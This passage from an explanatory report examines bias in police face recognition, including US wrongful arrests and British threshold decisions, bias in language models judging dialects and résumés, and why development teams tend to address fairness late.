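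This defence has some merit, because a careful check does prevent harm. If operators caught nine out of ten wrong matches, the rate for Black women at 0.8 would fall from about 10% to 1%. But the rate for white people would fall in the same proportion, so the relative gap would not change. The check would close the gap only if operators were better at spotting mistakes about Black women than about white people, and psychologists have long found that people tend to be worse at telling apart faces of other races.

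People are generally not very good at matching faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues gave volunteers a picture and a list of similar faces that software had picked from a passport database. The volunteers made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who did this work daily were no more accurate than students, but specialist facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate. Training can evidently help, but years of experience alone are not enough.

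Automation bias further weakens the human check. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, found that volunteers who were shown an earlier decision on whether two faces matched shifted their own judgements towards it. An operator who opens a list of candidates already knows that the software has rated them good matches.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

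American police departments commonly have similar rules, under which a match is only a lead. By June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had nevertheless counted 15 wrongful arrests after false matches. The true number may be higher, because suspects don't always learn that police used face recognition. These arrests show that the check is not sufficient, but nobody can tell how often it fails without knowing how many searches American police have run, and that number is unknown.

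In the first case to become widely known, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a blurry still from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photograph. Detectives then showed six photographs to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on the recording. The contractor picked Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody.

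Several people had checked the match by then, but their checks failed because they all relied on the same resemblance. A search finds the people in a database of millions who look most like the suspect, so if the suspect isn't in the database, the top candidate is an innocent lookalike. Asking an operator whether the two faces are similar adds little. Asking a witness to choose between that lookalike and five people who resemble the suspect less doesn't help much either, because even an honest witness may confirm the software's mistake.

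Evidence unrelated to the face can reveal a mistaken identification, if police look for it. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a false match and a photo line-up. Woodruff was eight months pregnant, and nothing suggested that the woman they were looking for was pregnant. *Arrested by AI* (2025), a Washington Post investigation, found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, and that most of these departments were breaking their own rules.

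Most of the people in the early cases were Black, as one would expect from software with higher false positive rates for Black faces, though unequal policing would also contribute. A later case involved Robert Dillon, who is white. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant, and software rated Dillon a 93% match. A witness then picked his photo from a line-up, and police arrested him in 2024, although he lived about 300 miles away. Prosecutors dropped the case, and Dillon sued.

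A score of 93% measures how alike two face templates are, not the probability that the person is guilty. If the real offender isn't in the database, the chance that the top candidate committed the crime is zero, whatever the score. Equal error rates would spread wrongful arrests more evenly across groups but wouldn't prevent them. An algorithm with identical error rates for every group could have made the same mistake about Dillon, and the police could have handled it just as badly.

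Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams bars its police from arresting someone based only on a face recognition match, or only on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. They must also have some independent reason to suspect the person.

### What British inspectors found

Ministers asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use the search and whether the bias had affected anyone. It reported in November 2026. According to CaraComp's account of the findings, British police ran 291,341 such searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match. That percentage may not cover exactly the same searches as the council's older figure of 56%, but it does not suggest that forces had gone back to a strict threshold.

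The inspectors found that in some cases officers had placed "excessive reliance on potential matches without carrying out sufficient checks". Forces did not always record their searches, so someone could become a suspect with no record of why. Some forces also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, so people who should not have been in the database could be falsely matched. The ICO's own audits of police forces had found room for improvement in training, record-keeping and checks for bias, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*.

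These findings weaken the Home Office's defence. If forces don't record how a person became a suspect, the absence of reported wrongful arrests is poor evidence that none occurred. Counting only wrongful arrests also leaves out people whom officers questioned and released. England and Wales's elected police and crime commissioners had already made a similar point when the test results came out. Preston, Lowe and colleagues called the bias "concerning" in *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, and the technology news site DIGIT quotes the commissioners as saying that the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design".

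A person who is wrongly matched can also lose time and dignity without being arrested. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime in London, says that police detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. Live cameras, which compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, had wrongly matched him. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used such cameras, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office.

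### The replacement and the proposed law

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the company Idemia for a national face-matching service. The government's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's tests reports that the algorithm can search accurately at settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". In December 2025 the department planned to trial the algorithm in early 2026 and expected it to be operational later that year. In November 2026 the inspectors' report still described the algorithm that forces were using as more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

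The result is promising, but the old algorithm also had such settings. The laboratory found no statistically significant differences in its false positive rates at a threshold of 0.85, and no false positives at 0.9. The police rejected a stricter setting because it returned too few matches. The new algorithm will be an improvement if it still finds enough people in poor CCTV stills at a fair threshold, which only trials with real police images can establish. A lack of statistical significance is also weak evidence of equal error rates when a test includes only a few dozen people from each group. At 0.85, the old algorithm's false positive rate was still 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women.

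The government intends to base the initial settings on the laboratory's evidence and to monitor how fair the service is in use. The police may then consider changing the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". The chiefs' council made both of its 2024 decisions in much the same way.

On 4 November 2026 the government announced a law on police use of face recognition. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the Home Office promises new safeguards and an independent watchdog to oversee how police use this and later technologies. Parliament has not yet passed the law. A watchdog with access to test results would at least have learned of the bias in 2024, when police chiefs were still deciding which threshold to use.

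## Bias in language models

Face recognition does one task with known right answers, whereas large language models write, summarise and score all kinds of text, and some questions they are given, such as how employable someone sounds, have no recorded answer. Researchers therefore usually give a model two versions of a text that differ only in a sign of race or sex, and compare its responses. In tests from 2025 and 2026, a Black or female name on a résumé mostly either made little difference to interview decisions or helped the applicant. Writing in a Black American dialect still counted heavily against people.

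### How a model learns associations

A language model learns by predicting the next word in vast amounts of text, so it has to pick up which words tend to appear together. If writers use "she" near "nurse" more often than "he", the model will learn to expect "she" there without being told that nurses are women.

Inside the model, each word becomes a list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. The Word Embedding Association Test, which Ahmad and colleagues describe, compares these lists to measure stereotypes. Suppose male names have an average similarity of 0.4 to career words and 0.3 to family words, and female names have the reverse. Male names then lean towards careers and female names towards family by 0.1 each, a difference of 0.2. If the names had no link to either set of words, the difference would be about zero.

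Developers remove some of this bias. They filter offensive pages out of the training text. They then train the model on human feedback, using people's ratings of its answers to make the preferred kind more likely. Raters will mark down an answer that insults women or Muslims, but they are much less likely to notice that the model's advice changes slightly with the name of the person asking, because they see one answer at a time.

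*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), by Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues, tested whether models that appear unbiased still make stereotyped associations. The researchers gave models a list of words, such as "professional" and "kitchen", and two labels, such as a man's name and a woman's name, and asked them to write one of the labels after each word. According to a summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), GPT-4 showed little or no bias on standard tests and mostly refused to agree with stereotypes, but it still matched words to labels in stereotyped ways. This bias was strongest for race and tended to be greater in larger models.

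Pairing words in a test is quite different from making a decision about a person, and psychologists have long disagreed about what the human version of the test measures. The associations a model produces also depend on how the question is worded. In *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its own word pairs, but only after a follow-up question.

### The same content in two dialects

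*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger gap between what models state openly and the associations they make. African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar, in which a speaker might say "I be so happy when I wake up" where standard American English has "I am so happy". The researchers put 2,019 tweets in the dialect, and a standard translation of each, into sentences such as "a person who says this tends to be...". They then compared how likely the model was to continue each version with particular adjectives. If "lazy" had a probability of 2% after the dialect version and 1% after the standard one, the model associated laziness with the dialect. The results were similar for tweets that did not match in meaning.

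They tested twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, without ever mentioning race. For comparison, they also asked the models about African Americans directly. These were the strongest associations in GPT-3, which had no training with human feedback, and in its successor GPT-3.5, which had:

| | Asked about African Americans | Shown African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
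| GPT-3.5 | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |

Training with human feedback made the models' open descriptions flattering but left the hidden ones about as negative as before. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives linked to the dialect went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. These adjectives were more negative than the stereotypes that white Americans and others had reported in any of the surveys the researchers compared, which go back to 1933. Larger models processed the dialect better but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

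The models' associations with dialect carried over into their decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor or economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants convicted of murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. These figures measure the strength of an association and don't predict verdicts, since no court decides cases on a tweet. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with errors, and found that general hostility to unusual English does not explain the results.

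Hofmann and colleagues think the hidden prejudice survives because developers know about open racism and train against it, while common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. Haq and Saldías cite evidence that some training steps worsen the bias. Automatic filters for quality and offensiveness disproportionately remove African American English, which makes up at most 0.18% of the documents in major training sets. Reward models, which stand in for human raters during later training, also often score standard English higher.

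### Dialect in newer models

The 2024 results concern models that are now several generations old. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and collected more than four million yes-or-no judgements. In one experiment he changed the name in a short biography, and in the other he changed the dialect of a text but kept its content the same.

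All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by 3 percentage points on average, but rated writers of African American English as less hireable than writers of standard English, by 31 points. The dialect gap was 69 points for whether the writer seemed educated and 18 for whether they seemed intelligent. The advantage for Black names was confined to hiring, and 18 of the models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by 6 points on average.

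Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors look for. A lower score for Lakisha than for Emily is easy to spot and embarrassing, whereas few people check how a model reacts to grammar. The pattern fits this explanation, but the experiment did not test it because it did not include developers' training data.

The size of the dialect gap should be treated with some caution because it is based on 15 personal introductions and 20 messages, which Törnberg converted into the dialect by applying a list of its features. Hofmann and colleagues found that stereotypes grow stronger as these features become denser, so someone who uses only a few of them would probably face a smaller penalty. An employer could argue that standard English matters for some jobs, which might justify a lower score for professional tone but not rating the same ideas as less intelligent.

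*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which three models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets, each pair containing two dialect versions of the same message, for twelve traits such as politeness and laziness. The gaps between the ratings of the two dialects were mostly small to moderate when the models rated each tweet alone, but generally grew when the models saw both versions together, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. Recruiters usually want applicants ranked against each other, so a test that scores them one at a time may understate the bias in actual use.

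Telling the models which dialect they were reading often widened the gaps further. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found the same with seven regional dialects of German. Hofmann and colleagues' models were flattering when the group was named, but that study named African Americans, while the later ones named a dialect. The results may differ because the models had been trained to speak well of a race but not of a way of speaking.

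Retraining has helped only in part so far. Kondapally and colleagues trained a version of Llama, Meta's openly available model, to give both tweets in a pair the same scores. The average gap shrank for half of the traits but grew for others, and the results were less reliable when the model compared tweets directly. Bias against the dialect also varies between models. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), models had to choose how a text in the dialect should continue. Phi-4 picked standard English 60% of the time, while Gemma-3 picked the dialect 63% of the time.

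### Swapping names on résumés

Social scientists have long tested employers for bias by sending them identical applications under different names. In the best-known American experiment, from 2004, applications with white-sounding names received 50% more replies than those with Black-sounding names. A later experiment with about 83,000 applications found a gap of about two percentage points. Researchers now run the same test on language models, which can read many thousands of résumés in a day.

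Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used real applications from 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. Each application included a résumé and a transcript of a recorded interview. The researchers first had GPT-3.5 score the original applications from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to get a 5, but less likely to get at least a 4. These differences alone do not establish bias, because the groups may have differed in experience.

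Gaebler, Goel and colleagues made eight versions of every application, covering both sexes and four racial groups, by changing only names, pronouns and similar details. They then had eight models score them. Women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally scored moderately higher than white ones. With GPT-3.5, the pattern remained when the researchers told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines and when they changed the district from a racially diverse one in Texas to a mostly white one in West Virginia. In the published version of the study, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), they suspect that the cause is later training meant to correct bias.

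Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, give this idea some support by comparing 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model decided whether to offer a phone interview to each candidate in 24,024 pairs that differed only in name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only 2023 model, favoured white names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. None of the later models significantly favoured white names or men. Most favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, and most favoured women, by up to 5.8. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. One old model is weak evidence of a general change between generations, though the later models' results agree closely.

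A name affected the decision more often than these averages suggest. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the decision differed in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. Only the white candidate got an interview in 953 of them, and only the Black candidate did in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.1% of the total, which gives the 2.1-point gap. With one small version of Llama, the decision differed in 15% of pairs, but most of these differences offset each other, leaving a gap of 3 points.

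To study this instability more closely, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés for specific jobs, under names from eight combinations of race and sex. The facts in the summaries hardly changed with the name, but the sentence assessing how well the person suited the job sometimes did, and this could change a later hiring decision by another model. No group consistently gained or lost, so such a system would pass a bias audit that compared group averages, even though an applicant whose summary came out worse because of their name would have good reason to complain.

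### When realistic details change the result

Some early studies concluded that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that this worked only in simple tests. They gave models real résumés with altered names and four different warnings against bias. When the prompt described only the task, the models treated Black and white applicants almost equally. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to between 6 and 9 points in favour of Black applicants. For Mistral, an open model, it rose from 2 to 11 points.

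Meta's page includes phrases about wanting people from all backgrounds, but the gap stayed about the same when the researchers removed them. Asking the models to reason before answering eliminated the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The simple test gave no basis for predicting this.

A recruiter who read the models' explanations would have no reason to suspect bias. The researchers searched the explanations for any mention of race or sex and found none. They also looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed, and the model still gave only neutral reasons. Removing names would not eliminate the bias, because the models also favoured applicants who mentioned a historically Black college over those who mentioned a mostly white one of similar standing.

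Karvonen and Marks got better results by changing the models' internal state. They recorded this state while a model read about Black people and about white people, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction that represents race. If white applicants average 2 along this direction and Black applicants average 6, the method sets everyone to 4 and leaves the rest of the internal state unchanged. This reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the models and by up to 3.7 points for the others.

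### Why the experiments disagree

The results look contradictory partly because the studies asked different questions.

| Study | What changed | What the model judged | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington | Name | Rank among résumés | White people and men |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Name and pronouns | Hiring score | Women and minorities, moderately |
| Karvonen and Marks | Name or college | Interview | Black people and women, in realistic settings |
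| Gao and colleagues | Name | Phone interview | White people and men in 2023, later nobody or the reverse |
| Törnberg | Dialect | Hireable or not | Writers of standard English |
| Keita and colleagues | Name, pronouns and descriptions | Likely salary | Men |

The three models at the top of the table, unlike the rest, convert texts into numbers and rank résumés by how closely they match a job. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested them in 2024 and found that they favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. Because these models don't write answers, developers have less reason to train them to give fair-sounding ones.

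For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate each person's salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates than the female ones, by 1% to 2.8%. Part of the gap came from descriptions the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. But when both versions had the same descriptions, a male name and pronouns still raised the estimate in some models.

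A model could easily favour women for interviews and still estimate lower salaries for them. Developers have trained models to avoid discrimination in hiring, but estimates of pay reflect the fact that women earn less. Such an estimate may be accurate, but it becomes harmful when an employer uses it to make an offer, which is the same mistake as using medical costs to measure illness.

The effects of race and sex can also combine, as they did in face recognition. In an experiment with about 361,000 invented résumés, leading models favoured women but put Black men at a disadvantage, according to the researchers' summary in VoxDev, *AI in hiring*. Bias can also vary by industry. In *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024), seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and the bias was worst in health care.

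Even studies of the same model can reach opposite findings. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two studies of one version of ChatGPT. One found extensive racial and gender bias in résumé screening. The other found neither, but found discrimination based on pregnancy and political affiliation. Asking whether a language model is biased in hiring therefore makes little sense without specifying the version, the instructions and the decision.

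Favouring Black or female applicants does not solve the problem, because rejecting someone for having a man's name is still disparate treatment. Such favouring also does not help a Black applicant whose cover letter is written in dialect.

### From experiments to real decisions

All these experiments took place outside real hiring. The Texas district, for example, did not use algorithms to assess applicants, as far as Gaebler and colleagues knew. The experiments show how models respond to names and dialect, but not how many people have lost jobs. That evidence has to come from employers' records or from court cases such as the one against Workday, a maker of hiring software.

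Small gaps could still matter when a model screens many people. If an employer screens 50,000 men and 50,000 women and the interview rates differ by 2 percentage points, one group gets 1,000 fewer interviews. Human recruiters have prejudices too, but these vary from one recruiter to another. If many employers use the same model with similar instructions, an applicant may meet the same bias everywhere.

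A human decision-maker may not correct a model's bias. In another experiment at the University of Washington, 528 people chose between job candidates, with or without recommendations from a simulated AI. They showed little bias when choosing alone, but followed the AI's recommendations when these favoured one race.

Medicine allows a different kind of test, because later records can show whether a prediction was right. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* cites a study of a text model that estimated patients' opioid risk from their medical records, including doctors' notes. The model was less accurate for Black patients. Swapping names might not reveal this. If doctors write less about some patients, or describe the same pain differently, the model will have worse information about those patients whatever name is on the file. A hospital therefore needs to compare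 error rates between groups as well as test the model by swapping names.

### Testing a model with thousands of uses

The hospital software that predicted costs had one purpose, and a reviewer could have found the fault by reading its description. A general-purpose language model has no such description, because its developer trains it on text and a deployer later turns it into a résumé screener or a note-taker by writing a paragraph of instructions.

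This splits the review between the model's developer and its deployer. The developer can still change the data and training, but doesn't know which decisions the model will be used for. The deployer knows the decision, but can only start its review late, once the model is finished.

Developers cannot easily test every use in advance. Karvonen and Marks used details of three companies, two answer formats, an optional rule about selectivity and four warnings against bias. Testing every combination would take 48 versions of one task for each model. Gaebler and colleagues conclude that each application of a model needs its own audit. In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, Mao, Glenn and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 pairs of prompts for letters recommending applicants to a single surgical speciality, then compared the letters on 28 categories of words.

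Much of that work falls to deployers, who usually see only the model's output and cannot search the training text for the source of a gap. Even specialists have limited access. Hofmann and colleagues had to modify some of their tests of GPT-4 because OpenAI restricted access to its probabilities. Karvonen and Marks could not apply their successful internal correction to GPT-4o or Claude because it requires access to a model's inner workings. A deployer's results may also no longer hold when the developer releases a new version, as the differences between OpenAI's models in the study by Gao and colleagues suggest.

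Unlike the buyers of older systems, deployers can test a draft instruction on past applications before committing to it, and if they find a problem they can rewrite the instruction or choose another model the same day. But a small employer may not have enough applications to learn much. If it tested GPT-3.5-turbo on 200 pairs, it could expect the decision to differ in about 12 of them, with perhaps 8 favouring the white candidate and 4 the Black one, a split that could easily be due to chance. The developer could run the test on tens of thousands of pairs, but only if it knew the employer's instructions.

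## When fairness work starts, and what delays it

Employers who adopt a language model start with a finished product, so they can't check it for bias early in its development. Teams that build a system themselves could check much sooner, but many look for bias late or never. Part of the reason is the standard explanation, that bias is hard to see early and expensive to correct late. Teams also wait because they have no data on protected traits or no testable fairness requirement.

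### Learning from complaints

In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of how commercial teams deal with fairness. They interviewed 35 people who worked on products such as image captioning, web search and tutoring software, from 25 teams at ten major companies. They then surveyed 267 people who worked on machine learning.

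In the survey, 51% said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after launch, despite running user studies. One engineer said a team has to release its model, and then "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online". User studies miss problems partly because they are small. One chatbot researcher had eight or ten participants at a time. If a team picked ten users at random, a group that makes up 5% of users would be missing from the test 60% of the time.

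Teams looked for security risks in advance but usually investigated fairness only after a particular complaint. Few companies gave them much reason to do more. Only 21% of respondents said their team prioritised fairness a lot or a great deal, and 36% said not at all. Most interviewees got no reward for fairness work, and many did it in their own time.

Some teams started fairness work early. About 65% of respondents had some control over data collection, and 58% of those respondents considered fairness at that stage, or 38% of the whole sample.

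These figures come from an unusual group of people. Holstein and colleagues looked for interviewees on teams whose products had been in the news for bias, and such teams naturally have stories of discovering it late. They recruited more broadly for the survey, through contacts and social media, but people who answer questions about fairness probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so typical practice at the time may have been worse.

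### Two newer studies

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people about AI projects in 23 countries. They left fairness out of their recruiting messages to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it. Some participants had barely heard of fairness, and one said a model is fair if its accuracy is above 80%.

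Eleven participants reported using no techniques to promote fairness. Eleven used ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy, as a stand-in for fairness (one table in the paper gives 16). Only three used measures designed to assess fairness, such as a comparison of error rates between groups. When fairness competed with performance or deadlines, 16 left it out of the decision and four put it first. One of the four said they would extend a deadline if they could not guarantee fair data. Another participant, who treated fairness as negotiable, would deliver on time and tell the customer which problems remained.

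Up to half of the participants had noticed problems in the data early in a project, so ignorance doesn't fully explain the delay. One developer of image software in Canada saw that a dataset came mostly from Hispanic people, but reported that they used no fairness techniques, measured only accuracy and had no fairness requirement to meet.

Most participants worked in teams of four to twelve people, and the study does not cover large companies with ethics teams. It shows how fairness work gets left out, but a sample of 26 volunteers can't show how often this happens across the industry.

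A larger survey, *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025), had more favourable results. It covered 414 people in 43 countries in August and September 2024, 107 of whom had no experience of developing AI. Among those with experience, 68% said they always or often considered ethical principles in their work, and 12% said they rarely or never did. About half of the managers said their company regularly audited its AI systems for ethics. Requirements analysts, who write down what a system has to do, were less consistent, and 24% rarely or never included ethics in the requirements.

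The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Baldwin and colleagues asked about ethics in general. Privacy was the principle respondents knew best and applied most. A developer who protects users' data but never compares error rates between groups could truthfully say they consider ethics all the time. People also tend to overstate how conscientious they are, even in anonymous surveys.

Even people who consider ethics often do so late. When Baldwin and colleagues asked developers how they reduced bias, the most common answer, from 60%, was evaluating the model's results, which is possible only once a model exists. About 49% said they included diverse training data. Across all roles, impact assessments, which should be done before building starts, were among the least used ways of reducing ethical risk.

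### The Collingridge dilemma

Developers' accounts fit an argument that lateness is built into the work:

1. The early choices of problem, prediction target and data fix much of the harm a system will do.
2. Most evidence of harm appears only when there is something to test.
3. Changes cost more as work accumulates.

It follows that teams tend to find harm when it is most expensive to correct.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the general form of this argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is obvious, change is slow and expensive. Scholars now call this the Collingridge dilemma. It is a standard reference in debates about new technology, but in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) find that authors cite it far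 more than they engage with his reasoning.

Collingridge wanted forms of control that could adapt as evidence came in, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025), a position paper on AI regulation. He did not think his dilemma made late discovery inevitable, though people sometimes cite it as if it did.

He was also writing about whole technologies that a society comes to depend on, such as a new kind of transport. A single software project is much smaller, and its developers usually know more at the start. A company that starts a project to score job applicants by computer in 2026 can read about Amazon's failure, while the first company to try it had no earlier failures to learn from. The argument therefore has to be tested against what happens in software projects.

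### How much the early choices settle

The first step is well supported. The American care programme went wrong when its developer chose cost as the target, and adjusting the threshold later would not have made the score a good measure of illness. Most of the people Holstein and colleagues interviewed said their teams saw the training data, rather than the model, as the most important place to intervene. An engineer who worked on automated essay scoring said the system needed examples of high-scoring essays by Black students, which were very rare in the data. The team couldn't easily find more without first paying people to score large numbers of essays.

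But fairness also depends on what happens after a system is built. An early review of the Dutch benefits model's data would have missed the worst damage, which came after the model had selected cases. British police could greatly reduce the bias of a finished facial recognition system by raising its match threshold.

### When harm becomes visible

The second step is only partly true. Some harms are visible in a written plan, while others appear only in use.

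| Harm | Earliest point at which someone could find it | What finding it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A care programme favours patients with high bills over sicker ones | Planning | A comparison of bills with diagnoses |
| An image captioner calls women doctors nurses | Testing | Enough pictures of women doctors |
| A face search returns too many wrong matches for Black women | Testing | Searches for volunteers from every group |
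| A change meant to improve fairness makes a product worse for some users | Use | Reports from those users |

Teams can often find a problem in testing instead of after launch, but only if somebody thinks to look for it. In one of Holstein and colleagues' cases, developers found bias in an image captioner because they had discussed what might go wrong and built their test pictures to check for it.

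Such discussions depend on what the people in the room know. Another captioning system recognised celebrities from some countries but misidentified major stars from other countries. One of its developers said that nobody on the team knew what all the missing celebrities looked like, so they couldn't check whether new pictures showed the right people. In a survey question about tools, 67% of those asked said pooling such knowledge between teams would be very or extremely useful.

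General-purpose systems fit the second step better, because their developers can't foresee every use. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites the observation that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies released it widely.

Even so, uncertainty alone can't explain why teams wait. Security flaws are also hard to foresee, and attackers find new ones after every launch, yet the teams that Holstein and colleagues studied looked for those in advance. They could have looked for fairness problems in advance too, even if they missed some.

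### The price of a late change

An early choice takes longer to change once later work depends on it. Suppose a team needs eight weeks to gather data, three to train a model and two to test it. If someone notices a bad prediction target before the team gathers data, changing the plan takes a day. If no one notices until the end of testing, the team may have to repeat all 13 weeks of work.

An early review can still look like a poor use of time to the team's manager. If one project in ten has a bad target, and a one-week review catches half of these mistakes, the review saves an average of 0.65 weeks (0.1 × 0.5 × 13), which is less than the week it takes. It saves the team time only if testers would otherwise have found the mistake. The manager's calculation also leaves out the people who would be refused loans or care, and they are the reason to hold a review. A half-day review is easier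 to justify, since it would save as much time as it takes by catching just 8% of the bad targets.

Finding the cause of a problem adds to the work of fixing it. *Ethical Assurance* (2021), a paper on responsible design, quotes researchers who warn that problems in a running system can be difficult or impossible to trace to their source. Several of Holstein and colleagues' interviewees had spent a lot of time on fixes that did not work. Products that combine several models are especially hard to diagnose, because the fault may lie in any of the models or in how they interact.

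Some late repairs, however, take little work. The team with the biased captioner replaced the labels "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional". The captions became less specific, but they no longer called women doctors nurses, and nobody had to collect new pictures. In the survey, 40% of respondents had tried designs of this kind, which limit the damage when a model is wrong.

Simple fixes can also cause new problems. Teams sometimes blocked particular outputs instead of dealing with the cause, and interviewees reported that the blocking itself could be unfair to some users. Other obstacles aren't technical. With the British face search, a stricter threshold was hard to adopt because the police depended on the leads, which resembles Collingridge's original point that a technology is harder to change once people rely on it.

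Early changes can be wasteful too. Before testing, a team doesn't know which groups the model will serve badly or how much more data to collect. Developers told Holstein and colleagues that they guessed the amount, and one said it could take two weeks to learn whether a guess was right. It makes sense to settle the target before collecting data but keep some of the budget for gaps that testing reveals.

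The argument explains why late discovery is common, but not why teams skip cheap early checks or ignore problems they have already seen.

### No data on protected traits

To compare error rates between groups, a team has to know who belongs to which group. Many of the people Holstein and colleagues interviewed had demographic data only for whole regions or organisations, if at all. In their survey, 70% of those who answered the relevant question said tools for auditing fairness without individual demographic data would be very or extremely useful.

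Some of the reasons are legal. Companies that make software for American schools typically can't collect pupils' demographic data, because of school or district policies and FERPA, the federal law on the privacy of education records. Even where the law allows it, holding such data carries risks. The Dutch tax office broke the law by keeping nationality records it didn't need. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should hold no such data, though testing for bias is a far better reason to hold it than the tax office had.

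Teams have tried to work around missing demographic data. One team working on automated hiring built a program to estimate applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses. It made mistakes, and the team decided not to use it. Such mistakes tend to make bias look smaller. Suppose a system wrongly flags 20% of women and 10% of men, and the estimator gets 80% of each sex right. If the two groups are the same size, the people it labels as women are 80% women and 20% men, so their false positive rate is 18%. The rate for those it labels as men is 12%, so the measured gap is six points instead of the real ten.

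Figures for whole organisations can also mislead. A school may publish the racial make-up of its pupils, but if only its gifted classes use the software, the racial make-up of the users may be quite different. The few teams that tried to use such figures soon gave up for lack of time.

Researchers have proposed encrypting the data so that a company can use it only for audits. Interviewees thought the technology would solve only part of the problem, because they would still have to persuade clients and policymakers that a leak was unlikely. Testing a system by swapping names or dialects in a text requires no information about real users, but it can't replace comparing error rates.

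Missing demographic data also delays fairness work. A team can ask people about their race or disability when it first collects their data. If it waits until someone complains, it has to contact everyone again, and many won't answer.

### Requirements nobody can test

Engineers build what the requirements describe, and testers check the result against them. A data science manager told Boufaied and colleagues that fairness would lose priority unless someone explicitly made it a product requirement. Another participant called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Ten of the 26 participants said their organisations did not formally document fairness requirements, and some of them relied on meetings instead.

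Writing "be fair" into a requirements document doesn't help much. Boufaied and colleagues quote a sample requirement that a loan system must ensure applicants are "treated fairly regardless of their financial background". It doesn't specify what an engineer should measure. Taken literally, it might even stop the lender from considering income and debts, which a loan decision is supposed to depend on.

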